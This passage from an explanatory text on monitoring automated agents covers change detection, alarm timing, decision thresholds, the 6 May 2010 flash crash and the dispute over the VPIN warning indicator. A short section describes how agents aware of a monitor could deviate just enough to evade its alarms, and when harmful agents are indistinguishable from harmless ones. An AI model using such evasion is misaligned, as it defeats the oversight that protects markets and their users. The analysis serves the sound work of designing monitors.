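Monitoring agents as a group can help with this, because one change affects many agents at once. If their data streams are independent, the evidence adds up. A hundred agents whose readings each shift by 0.1 give 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 units of information per time step, as much as one agent whose readings shift by 1. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple method that runs a CUSUM on each stream and raises the alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. It works best when many streams change, since the unchanged ones add mostly noise.

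An exchange can combine the streams this way, but if a hundred shops each dealt with one agent, every shop would have to wait for a faint signal to build up. Pooling also fails if the agents share a model or a news source, because their harmless reactions then add up too.

### In time to act

The response to an alarm has two parts, deciding and acting, so the alarm comes in time only if

detection delay + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

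Suppose the marketplace takes one reading a minute, and serious damage follows 40 minutes after the agents' behaviour changes. The staff need 15 minutes to decide whether an alarm is real and five more to suspend the agents. A setting that gives one false alarm every 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, detects the clear shift after 10 minutes on average, so the agents are suspended after 30. A setting that gives one false alarm every million minutes, or nearly two years, takes 24 minutes on average to detect the same shift, so the agents are suspended after 44 minutes, four minutes after the damage occurs.

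Here the monitor has to accept frequent false alarms to respond in time. Automating the decision would cut the stricter setting's time to 29 minutes, but then nobody would check an alarm before the agents stopped. For the faint shift, no reasonable setting works if staff check alarms first. Even with a false alarm every 50 minutes, the average detection delay is 33 minutes and the total is 53.

These are averages, so some alarms will come much later. Published delays can also look shorter than they are if they leave out the cases a detector missed. Itkin's delay of 11 to 13 tokens rises to 56 to 66 when missed passages are included. Tavakkoli and colleagues count a missed attack as an alarm at the end, and recommend that future tests check directly whether the alarm comes before the harm.

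AI agents may leave very little time to detect a failure before a run ends. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied a CUSUM-based detector to 1,882 recorded agent runs from another project, of which 771 failed. In 61 per cent of the failures, the run ended within three steps of going wrong, and the detector caught none of those. It caught about half of the failures that had at least nine steps left, but only 7 per cent had that many. Each run was a single task, and harmful behaviour by a group of agents may take longer to develop.

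### Behaviour that looks the same from outside

An observer cannot detect some kinds of danger from outside, even knowing exactly what harmful and harmless behaviour look like. Let P be the probability of each possible record of events when the agents are harmless, and Q its probability when they are dangerous. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, the observer does best by choosing whichever makes the record more probable, and this choice is right with probability ½ Σ max(P, Q), summed over all possible records.

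The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the difference between them. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the expression becomes

best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2, where TV = ½ Σ |P − Q|

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of behaviour produce every record equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same record. Suppose harmless agents cause a burst of selling on 10 per cent of days and dangerous agents on 40 per cent. TV is then 0.3, and an observer who sees only whether a burst occurred on a given day can correctly tell which kind of agent is acting at most 65 per cent of the time.

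If the total variation distance (TV) is 0, the best possible accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. Tavakkoli and colleagues apply this limit to groups of agents that a service can see only through their requests. It would also apply to telling two colluding sellers from two honest ones if both pairs happened to leave the same record of prices. A better algorithm or a more powerful computer would not help, because the record lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

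A longer record often helps because small differences add up, and damage on the monitored venue eventually appears in the record. But if the record differs only once the damage is done, the alarm comes too late.

Agents that know about the monitoring could stay close to normal behaviour. Ramtin and colleagues analysed an adversary who knows how strict the alarm is and deviates from normal just little enough that a true alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one. Each step then does little damage, but the adversary has much longer to act. In their model, setting the monitor to raise false alarms less often lets such an adversary do more total damage before the alarm.

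### What each mistake costs

Overall accuracy is a poor goal for a monitor when danger is rare. In the marketplace with one dangerous minute in 10,000, a detector that never went off would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Let p be the probability of danger given the evidence so far, L the loss that acting now would prevent, and c the cost of acting when nothing is wrong. Acting is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

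p > c / (c + L)

Suppose L is $10 million. If a short pause costs $10,000, it is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Only 1 per cent of the marketplace's alarms are true, but that is well above the threshold. If the only possible response is a shutdown costing $1 million, p must exceed 9 per cent. The monitor should then wait for a second alarm, which raises p to about 50 per cent, provided the damage would not happen in the extra minute. A monitor with a cheap response can therefore act earlier, on weaker evidence.

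This calculation treats each decision separately, whereas a real monitor can always wait for one more observation. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved that version of the problem for a change that is equally likely to begin at each step, with a fixed penalty for a false alarm and another for every step of delay. The best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has happened crosses a threshold, which the two penalties determine.

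Damage compounds in a feedback loop, so a fixed penalty for each step of delay is unrealistic. Halme and Koivunen describe H. Vincent Poor's variant of CUSUM for cases in which the penalty is multiplied by β at every step. It adds ln(β) to each observation's score, so the total rises even when the evidence is neutral. For the two booksellers' programs, which raised prices by about 27 per cent a round, β would be about 1.27 and the variant would add about 0.24 each time.

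False alarms and missed dangers often hurt different people. An exchange that halts trading loses fees immediately, while investors bear most of the losses from a crash that nobody stopped. The exchange and its regulator could therefore agree on the probability of danger and still disagree about when to act.

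## What happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes and index futures fell more than 5 per cent in about five minutes, then regained most of the loss in roughly 15. No news could explain either move. The staff of the imaginary marketplace needed 15 minutes to check an alarm. If they had received one when the plunge began, they would have finished checking it at about the time prices had mostly recovered.

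The CFTC, which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated the crash. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 18 May 2010. Their staffs' final report, dated 30 September, became the official account. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the final report's main findings at length and test part of the report with their own data.

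### A nervous morning

Investors were already worried that Greece might default on its debts. In one day, the yearly cost of insuring Greek government bonds rose from 8.4 to 9.4 per cent of the sum insured. From the 9:30 a.m. opening to 2 p.m., the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost 1.5 per cent. By 2:30 the VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to swing, was 22.5 per cent above its opening level. The CFTC and SEC staffs called this a significant but not extraordinary day.

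The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000, and E-minis traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). According to the final report, buyers had become scarce well before the crash. Standing offers to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

| New York time | Event |
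|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A large automated sale of E-minis starts |
| 2:41 | Futures and share indexes begin to plunge |
| 2:45:28 | The CME's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45–2:47 | The main share indexes reach their lows |
| 2:51 | The large sale ends |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

### The program that counted only volume

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but Reuters identified it as Waddell & Reed from an internal CME document, in a story that NBC5 carried in May 2010.

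The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts that had traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Selling in proportion to volume is a common way to avoid disturbing a market, because a busy market can usually absorb more. The sale was unusually large, but according to the final report, the same company had made a comparable one within the previous 12 months, using manual orders and programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

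High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They had built up about 3,300 contracts by 2:41, but such firms rarely hold much for long, and over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000 of them. With few other buyers, they then began to buy and resell the same contracts among themselves. According to the final report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, but together ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

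This reselling counted as volume, so the program sold faster. A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose other trading totals 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands n times within the minute, including the program's own sale. Total volume V then settles where V = 10,000 + 0.09 × n × V, which gives V = 10,000 / (1 − 0.09n).

| Times each contract changes hands (n) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
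|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 6 | 21,700 | 1,960 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

If n is 12 or more, volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute. This is a feedback loop like the one between the two booksellers, except that the program responded to volume instead of a rival's price. A rule that slowed the sale when prices fell would have weakened the loop. The regulators concluded that heavy trading is an unreliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market. A monitor that used volume to judge the market's health would have had the same flaw as the program.

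By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' standing offers had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

### From futures to shares

The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, in which traders buy something where it is cheap and sell a near-equivalent where it is expensive. When selling made E-mini futures cheap relative to SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500 shares, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY or the shares themselves. This brought new buyers to the futures market but spread the selling to the share market. In *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement on the final report, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said "there was no one culprit" and called the links between markets a major lesson of the day.

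There was then a second crash, in some individual shares, while the E-mini was recovering. According to the final report, many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price moves so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers while investors' stop-loss orders kept adding sales.

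Some of these sales went through at "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices such as one cent. Firms posted these quotes to meet a rule that they quote a price at all times, and didn't expect anyone to accept them. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. Procter & Gamble, a household-goods company and one of the 30 in the Dow, fell 36 per cent from its price at 2:40.

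The preliminary report shows that about 86 per cent of US-listed securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 prices. Exchange-traded funds like SPY, which usually hold many different shares, made up about 70 per cent of the securities that fell by 60 per cent or more.

The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. They let smaller deviations stand, including about 87,000 trades in the preliminary data at between 10 and 60 per cent below the 2:40 price.

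### Which automatic stops worked

Before completing a trade, the CME's computers checked whether the new price would trigger enough stop-loss orders to move the E-mini more than six points (about half a per cent) further. If so, they paused all E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The CME had used the same mechanism several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

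Trading in the E-mini paused automatically at 2:45:28, about four and a half minutes after the plunge began, when the contract had already lost about 5 per cent. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The E-mini rose from a low of 1,056 points to 1,118 by 2:53, even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. Under the rules of the time, exchanges stopped trading if the Dow fell 10, 20 or 30 per cent in a day, but a 10 per cent fall at or after 2:30 p.m. did not count. At its lowest, at 2:45 p.m., the Dow was down 995 points, or 9.2 per cent, from the previous day's close. Only a 20 per cent fall could have stopped trading by then, and that would have closed the market for the day.

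The late-afternoon exemption was a response to an unnecessary market closure on 27 October 1997, the only day by 2010 on which the market-wide breaker had stopped trading. The breaker first halted trading at 2:36 p.m. When trading resumed half an hour later, prices quickly fell to the second threshold, which ended the session early. The Dow had lost about 7 per cent, and regulators and exchanges agreed that this did not justify closing the market. In 1998 they raised the thresholds and relaxed the rules for the end of the day. These changes made unnecessary closures rarer, but they also meant that the breaker could not respond to a sudden 10 per cent fall at 2:45 p.m.

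E-mini futures had a separate limit on how far the price could fall in a day, also set at 10 per cent. The E-mini's low was 9.3 per cent below the previous day's close. The CME had abolished a 5 per cent limit in January 2008, after which the E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent on 21 days.

Individual shares had no circuit breaker that applied across exchanges, though regulators soon introduced one. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, but other exchanges did not, so brokers could send their orders elsewhere. The CFTC and SEC staffs reported that some people thought the NYSE's rule deepened the fall by pushing sellers towards exchanges with few buyers, while others thought it gave buyers time to arrive. In the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for funds like SPY, under a rule that allowed this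 when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to reply.

### Fast traders behaved as usual

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders had behaved differently that day. Their data covered every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and identified the buyer's and seller's accounts by code. More than 15,000 accounts had traded.

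The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little, using only the three days before the crash. An account qualified if it met three conditions:

- It traded at least ten contracts on one of those days.
- It ended each day with a position averaging no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume.
- Its position stayed close to that level during the day.

They called the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. The classification used no data from 6 May, so an account's behaviour in the crash could not affect which group it was in.

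On the day of the crash, the High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500, which are tiny amounts compared with a sale of 75,000. In the 13 minutes ending at 2:45:28, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Arbitrageurs probably bought most of the difference, since they could limit their risk by selling shares at the same time.

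The researchers then compared each group's second-by-second changes in holdings with price changes in the same second and the 20 before it. During the fall, this relationship changed significantly for the Market Makers but stayed almost the same as on the three earlier days for the High Frequency Traders. The High Frequency Traders' aggressive selling of about 2,000 contracts coincided with a further price fall, but these firms shed contracts quickly every day.

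Ordinary behaviour can still make a fall worse. On normal days, High Frequency Traders made about 34 per cent of the purchases that accepted a seller's best standing offer, but 58 per cent of the last such purchases before the price rose. They did much the same when prices fell, and the pattern also held on 6 May.

An outside monitor that compared each fast trader with its own usual behavior would probably have raised no alarm, because the fast traders were behaving normally. The change was in the market around them, where one very large seller met very few buyers. To detect this, a monitor would have had to look at the balance between sellers and buyers across the whole market.

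The study's data contain only completed trades, so they cannot show whether firms withdrew offers that nobody had yet accepted, which is mostly how buyers withdraw from a market. The study is also not an independent check on the official account. Kirilenko and a co-author had been full-time CFTC employees, and the final report drew partly on an early version of the paper to describe what happened in the E-mini.

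### Broken links between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasize arbitrage more, especially the moment it stopped. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash* (2019), combines snapshots of the order book taken every 25 milliseconds with Waddell & Reed's own records of its sale. They estimate that the prices of the E-mini and SPY diverged at about 2:44:27, a minute before the CME's pause, and converged again at about 2:53:33.

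While the link was broken, a trader could in principle have made an easy profit by buying in one market and selling in the other, but too few did. The fund company could then sell only to buyers already in the futures market. This was costly because buyers in the share market were paying more for nearly the same thing.

This account differs from the official one mainly in the role of arbitrage. The regulators described arbitrageurs carrying the selling from futures to shares, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the crash became so severe because arbitrageurs stopped doing this. Both can be true, since arbitrage could have spread the selling after 2:32 and then failed in the final minute.

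Evidence from individual shares gives the researchers' argument some support. According to an article about the study in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the shares whose prices first differed between exchanges were the first to crash. But this order of events does not prove that broken links between the markets caused the crash, because traders may have stopped linking the markets in response to the rapid fall in prices. The researchers call their evidence "suggestive".

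The company's records helped settle a narrower dispute. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, the program would be harder to blame for pushing prices down. Menkveld and Yueshen found in the records that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best price available.

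### Did the pause end the crash?

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, question whether the CME's pause caused prices to recover, although the recovery began right after it. They reconstructed the E-mini order book to the millisecond and compared it with orders for SPY on Nasdaq, a share exchange whose computers were in New Jersey. They also studied the public record of SPY trades on all exchanges.

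When the E-mini's price changes in Chicago, traders normally adjust their SPY orders almost immediately. On 6 May, until the pause, the adjustment took 7 to 8 milliseconds, not much longer than the 4 milliseconds light needs to cover the distance. After the pause, the researchers could detect no response for about eight minutes, and the normal pattern returned only at about 2:55.

The widest gaps between E-mini and SPY prices also came after the pause. For about three minutes from 2:46:30, SPY traded above the E-mini, at times by five index points or more. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs had kept buying E-minis and selling SPY during the fall, and built up large positions in both until they reached the risk limits set by their clearing firms, which guarantee their trades. If so, the break in the link between the two prices was a result of the crash as well as a possible cause.

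Despite these findings, the pause may have helped. E-mini prices began to recover, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without it. But the pause covered only one venue and did not restore normal trading between that venue and the others, and some of the most absurd share prices came minutes later.

Aldrich and colleagues also propose a different explanation for the recovery. As the plunge began, reports of some SPY trades began reaching the public record late, so traders saw increasingly outdated prices. Once the delay passed 90 seconds, the rules required the trades to be labelled as late, and the recovery began shortly afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because the prices they saw conflicted, and returned when the labels removed the confusion. The late reports may equally have been a side effect of frantic trading. The researchers call the idea preliminary and acknowledge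 that the pause may have been necessary for the labels to catch up.

They broadly agree with the regulators that a nervous market and a badly executed sale caused the fall, an explanation they find consistent with their data. They think it very unlikely that Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom prosecutors later accused, caused the crash. They also compare the day with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled its highest number of messages ever. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon and the flow of messages was just as heavy, but there was no flash crash, so heavy traffic in a nervous market was not enough to cause one.

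Several explanations fit the data, so fitting the data is only weak support for any one of them. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the fund company's program, the pause or the late reports. Outside researchers had a nearly complete record of what the trading programs did that day, and years to study it, but they never saw the programs' rules and could not establish why many of the programs withdrew.

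### Minutes to crash, months to explain

The regulators found the large seller within five days. On 11 May, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, told Congress that a single trader had accounted for about 9 per cent of E-mini volume during its sale. All E-mini trading happened on one exchange, which kept a single record with account codes. The CFTC could also order traders to explain themselves, and it ordered more than 40 large ones to do so.

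Even so, the CFTC could not see who was trading in real time. It received the day's trades overnight, and its software gave staff a list of suspicious patterns the next morning. The CFTC had to ask the exchange for orders that had not led to trades.

Reconstructing the share market took much longer, because no single record of it existed. Between 2 and 3 p.m. there were more than 17 million trades. SEC staff had to combine an estimated five to ten terabytes of data from dozens of sources, and several features of the records slowed them down:

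- Each exchange chose for itself what to record about an order, what to call it and how to arrange the file.
- A request to the NYSE's order-tracking system could take ten days to fill.
- Exchange records named the broker but not the investor behind an order. Brokers could supply that, but the same investor might appear under a different name at each one.

The SEC staff wrote that finding the large traders in such data often took weeks or longer. The staff were already working on a proposal for one combined record.

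The sources' clocks also disagreed, so staff had to adjust the times before they could put events in order. This matters when markets react to one another within 8 milliseconds. If a stock exchange's clock runs 20 milliseconds slow, a fall in shares that followed a fall in futures will appear to have come first, and an investigator may look for the cause in the wrong market. The E-mini data that Kirilenko and colleagues used recorded times only to the nearest second. Trades within the CME could still be put in order because the CME numbered them in sequence, but the data were useless for deciding which of two exchanges had moved first.

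The plunge lasted less than five minutes. Preliminary findings, released 12 days later, described the collapse in liquidity but offered only working hypotheses about its cause. The final report came out almost five months after the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page gives its release date as 30 September, a day before the heads of the two agencies announced it in their joint statement (2010).

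## Could anyone have seen the flash crash coming?

Seven weeks after the regulators' final report, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) claimed in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* that an indicator they had developed had been rising in the hours and days before the collapse. The indicator needed only the prices and sizes of completed trades, which data companies sell. If they were right, an outsider who knew nothing about the trading programs could still have had hours of warning.

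### How VPIN works

The indicator, VPIN ("volume-synchronized probability of informed trading"), is meant to measure the danger that market makers will lose money to traders who know something they don't. Market makers are the firms that stand ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, call orders from better-informed traders "toxic". Market makers who keep losing money may withdraw, which reduces liquidity.

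In the underlying model, news arrives in a given period with probability α. Informed traders then send orders at a rate μ, all on the same side of the market. Uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each send orders at a rate ε, with or without news. The share of orders that come from informed traders is αμ / (αμ + 2ε). An outsider cannot tell who is informed but can look for one-sided trading, so VPIN estimates this share from the imbalance between buying and selling:

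VPIN = Σ |buys − sells| / (n × V)

The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the trades, in order, into buckets that each hold the same volume V, however long they take to fill. The authors usually set V at one-fiftieth of an average day's trading.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket was buying and how much was selling.
3. Add up the imbalances in the last n buckets, ignoring their direction, and divide by the total volume. The usual n is 50. Each time a new bucket fills, drop the oldest.

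With buckets of 1,000 contracts and n = 3, the sums might look like this:

| Bucket | Buys | Sells | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 3 | 150 | 850 | 700 |

VPIN is 1,200 / 3,000 = 0.40. If the fourth bucket holds 100 buys and 900 sells, its imbalance of 800 replaces the first bucket's 100, and VPIN rises to 0.63. Heavy buying in one bucket does not cancel heavy selling in another, so a high reading does not show which way the price will go.

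VPIN updates more often in a busy market because each bucket holds the same trading volume. On 6 May 2010 it updated 137 times, compared with about 50 on an average day.

The second step caused most of the later argument. Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so a "buy" here means a trade that the buyer started by accepting a standing offer. Public records generally do not show who started a trade. The first version of VPIN counted all of a minute's trading as buys if the price had risen and as sells if it had fallen. The 2012 version divides each minute's volume according to the size of the price change. Half the volume counts as buys if the price has not moved, and 84 per cent does if it has risen by one standard deviation.

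### Two and a half hours of warning

In 2011, the three authors published a timeline of 6 May 2010. By 11:55 a.m. New York time, VPIN was in the top 10 per cent of its past readings for the E-mini, and by 1:08 p.m. it was in the top 5 per cent. By 2:30, two minutes before the large sale started, it had reached its highest level ever. They suggested that exchanges and regulators could slow or halt trading when VPIN was high.

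The authors had a commercial stake in the result. López de Prado was head of high-frequency futures trading at Tudor Investment Corporation, which held the trademark on VPIN, and the three disclosed that they had applied for a patent.

The 2012 paper also examined E-mini data from January 2008 to June 2011. Of the price moves larger than 0.75 per cent within a single bucket, 84 per cent came straight after a VPIN reading in the top quarter. But anyone using VPIN as a warning needs to know how often a large move follows a high reading, and most high readings preceded a small move.

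Easley and colleagues argue that the danger comes when VPIN stays high, because market makers can tolerate losses for a while. They therefore measured the largest price swing during each spell when VPIN stayed within a single narrow band of its top quarter. The swing exceeded 0.75 per cent in 52 per cent of spells, or in 79 per cent with the best-performing settings. The E-mini lost about 5 per cent in the crash, so the swings counted here were mostly choppy trading.

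### A record reached after the crash

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011), Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko rebuilt the VPIN indicator from a complete record of E-mini trades and confirmed that it rose through the day, to about 0.53 just before the crash. But VPIN had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about one trading day in 23. The 2012 version of VPIN had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. VPIN reached a record on 6 May, but only after 3 p.m., when most prices had already recovered.

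The exact reading depends on where the first bucket starts, which is arbitrary. The two researchers tried 400 starting points and got readings between 0.52 and 0.56 for the moment before the crash, none of which was a record.

They also found that the first version of VPIN rises when trading speeds up, even if buying and selling are balanced. It treats each minute's trading as all buys or all sells. When a bucket takes ten minutes to fill, the buying minutes and selling minutes partly cancel out. When it fills within one minute, there is nothing to cancel, and the imbalance is 100 per cent. The researchers worked out the average imbalance if a coin toss decided whether each minute counted as buying or selling:

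| Minutes needed to fill a bucket | Average imbalance from coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

Between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on 6 May, buckets filled in less than a minute, so VPIN had to rise sharply no matter who was buying or selling.

The 2012 version of VPIN has a related problem. It infers buying and selling from the size of price changes, so a run of large changes produces a high VPIN. Large price changes tend to cluster, so recent ones predict more. An indicator built from them will therefore predict turbulence even if it contains no information about informed traders.

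Comparing VPIN with simpler measures can test whether it adds anything. Andersen and Bondarenko calculated how much of the variation in later price swings each measure could explain on its own. One bucket ahead means after about a fiftieth of an average day's trading, and 50 buckets ahead means after about a full day's.

| Measure | Next bucket | Next 50 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| VPIN, first version | 2% | 7% |
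| Speed of trading alone, with no buy or sell information | 7% | 27% |
| VPIN, 2012 version | 10% | 36% |
| Volume over the previous day | 9% | 34% |
| VIX | 21% | 78% |

The VIX was a far better predictor than either version of VPIN. The first version did worse than the speed of trading alone, so its estimates of buying and selling made the forecast worse.

One variation looked more promising. When the researchers let buying and selling cancel across buckets, the measure showed sellers becoming steadily more dominant from about 1 p.m., with a sharp increase just after 2 p.m., half an hour before the large sale began. They warn that this measure follows the price closely and may only describe a fall already under way.

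### The authors' reply

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), who created the indicator, rejected all of this criticism in their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They wrote that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". They also argued that a few higher earlier readings were irrelevant, because on 6 May VPIN had stayed above its 99 per cent level for more than an hour before the crash.

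Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, checked that claim against their own data. An hour before the crash, the first version stood at its 95 per cent level and the 2012 version at its 79 per cent level. They add that a "99 per cent level" sounds rarer than it is. VPIN has about 50 readings a day, so even the top 1 per cent of readings can be spread over many days. For the 2012 version, they counted the days on which VPIN crossed each level at least once:

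| Alarm level | Share of days with an alarm | Days in a 250-day trading year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.2% | about 40 |
| 95% | 8.4% | about 21 |
| 99% | 3.1% | about 8 |

In an earlier article, VPIN's creators used the 90 per cent level to illustrate a rule for halting trading. Some of those 40 days a year would have been turbulent anyway, since the data include the 2008 financial crisis, but only one of them in two and a half years had a flash crash. By 2 p.m. on 6 May, the VIX, compared with its average over the previous month, was also near its 99 per cent level, while the 2012 version of VPIN was at about 80 per cent.

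The two sides also disagreed about how to tell which trades were buys. VPIN's creators held that modern trading is too fast for anyone to classify trades one by one. But Andersen and Bondarenko cite a study of Nasdaq shares in which the 2012 method misclassified 20 per cent of trading and a standard trade-by-trade rule only 9 per cent. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2015) used price quotes to classify E-mini trades accurately. They concluded that VPIN predicts turbulence only because turbulence causes systematic errors in its classification of trades.

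The critics have the better case about 6 May specifically. They published the number of earlier days with higher VPIN readings, and their result held across 400 starting points. VPIN was high that afternoon, but anyone watching it would have had no reason to treat that day differently from dozens of others.

### A test on 94 futures contracts

The largest test of VPIN came from computer scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who began studying it in 2011 at the suggestion of a CFTC commissioner. *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility* (Wu, Bethel and colleagues, 2013) used about 3 billion trades in 94 futures contracts, from January 2007 to July 2012. The researchers tried 16,000 combinations of the settings that a VPIN user must choose, such as bucket size and alarm level. This took less than 20 hours on one 32-core computer, so computing power is no obstacle to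 monitoring every major futures market at once.

With the best settings, 7 per cent of alarms were false. The median across all combinations of settings was about 20 per cent. Both figures depend on a generous definition of a true alarm. The researchers measured the largest price swing in a set period after each alarm, usually a tenth of a day for the best settings. They counted the alarm as true if that swing was larger than the average swing in 10,000 randomly chosen periods. A true alarm therefore means only that prices then swung more than average, which could be far less than a crash. The test also did not count the crashes that VPIN missed.

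Most of the E-mini alarms came when turbulence was easy to predict. With the alarm set at the 99 per cent level, they fell on 28 days, 20 of them in October and November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. Almost any alarm in those weeks would have counted as true, because alarms were judged against random periods from all five and a half years.

The researchers chose the best settings using the same data on which they reported the 7 per cent. Among 16,000 combinations, some will do well partly by luck, which will not carry over to new data. The 7 per cent is probably not due to luck alone, since 604 combinations had rates below 10 per cent. But for a fair estimate, the researchers would have needed to choose settings on, say, the years to 2009 and test them on 2010 to 2012, and they held back no period for testing.

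Andersen and Bondarenko also tested whether a simpler alarm would do as well. They raised one whenever the S&P 500's daily volatility was in its top tenth, and only 1.2 per cent of these alarms were false by a similar definition. When they used the top twentieth instead, none were false. This was an easier task than predicting 94 different markets, but it shows that a low false-alarm rate means little when the alarm only has to predict above-average turbulence.

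In *Testing VPIN on Big Data* (2014), Wu, Bethel and colleagues replied that the rate of zero came from cases in which no alarm had gone off. This seems mistaken, since one day in 20 falls in the top twentieth by definition. Their reply on the number of alarms is stronger. At the 99 per cent level, VPIN raised fewer than 20 alarms per contract in five and a half years, because they counted a run of high readings as a single event. They also denied that López de Prado's later affiliation with their laboratory had biased the work, although in the 2013 paper they thanked him and said they could not have started or finished it without his help.

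### Warning signs before a tipping point

VPIN is specific to financial markets. A more general theory of early warning comes from ecology and climate science. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues set it out in a widely cited 2009 review in *Nature*. It concerns systems with a tipping point, such as a clear lake that suddenly turns murky after years of slowly increasing pollution. Far from the tipping point, the lake recovers quickly from a small disturbance. Closer to it, the forces that restore the lake weaken, so recovery takes longer, although the water may look as clear as ever.

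An observer can look for this slowing without understanding the system. Suppose x is the system's distance from its normal state, and at each step

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + a random shock

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that is left after one step. It is also the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between each value and the next. If the shocks have variance s², the variance of x is s² / (1 − a²). As a approaches 1, recovery slows and both the autocorrelation and the variance rise:

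| Autocorrelation (a) | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance (with s² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Variance can rise because the shocks are larger or because the system is recovering more slowly. If the shocks double in size and the autocorrelation a stays at 0.5, the variance quadruples, but the system recovers just as quickly as before. Only the autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases, and measuring it takes a long record. With 50 observations, an estimate of a = 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a rise to 0.6 would be too small to detect.

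In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues looked for these signs before major crashes in five share indexes, three American and two European, over the past century. Variance rose strongly before the crashes, but the markets did not recover more slowly from disturbances. The researchers concluded that the crashes were probably not tipping points of this kind. They argued that growing shocks can cause a crash while a market is still far from any tipping point. They suggested rising variability as a warning sign but cautioned that it could cause false alarms.

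### Looking back only from disasters

Researchers often test a warning sign by taking a famous collapse and checking whether the sign appeared beforehand. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed why this is misleading. They simulated populations that stayed the same distance from a tipping point, and a few collapsed by chance. When they examined only those few, the standard warning signs had appeared before the collapse far more often than they should have.

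Choosing records because they end in collapse itself creates the warning signal. A stable population collapses by chance only if bad luck pushes it the same way several times in a row, and in the record such a run looks like slow recovery and growing variance. Boettiger and Hastings compare the error to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence.

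The early case for VPIN had this weakness, because its creators presented the indicator after the crash and used the crash as their main evidence. The simplest correction is to count the other days with equally high readings, as Andersen and Bondarenko did. The Berkeley test also avoids the problem, since it starts from the alarms and checks what came next.

### A fragile market still needs a trigger

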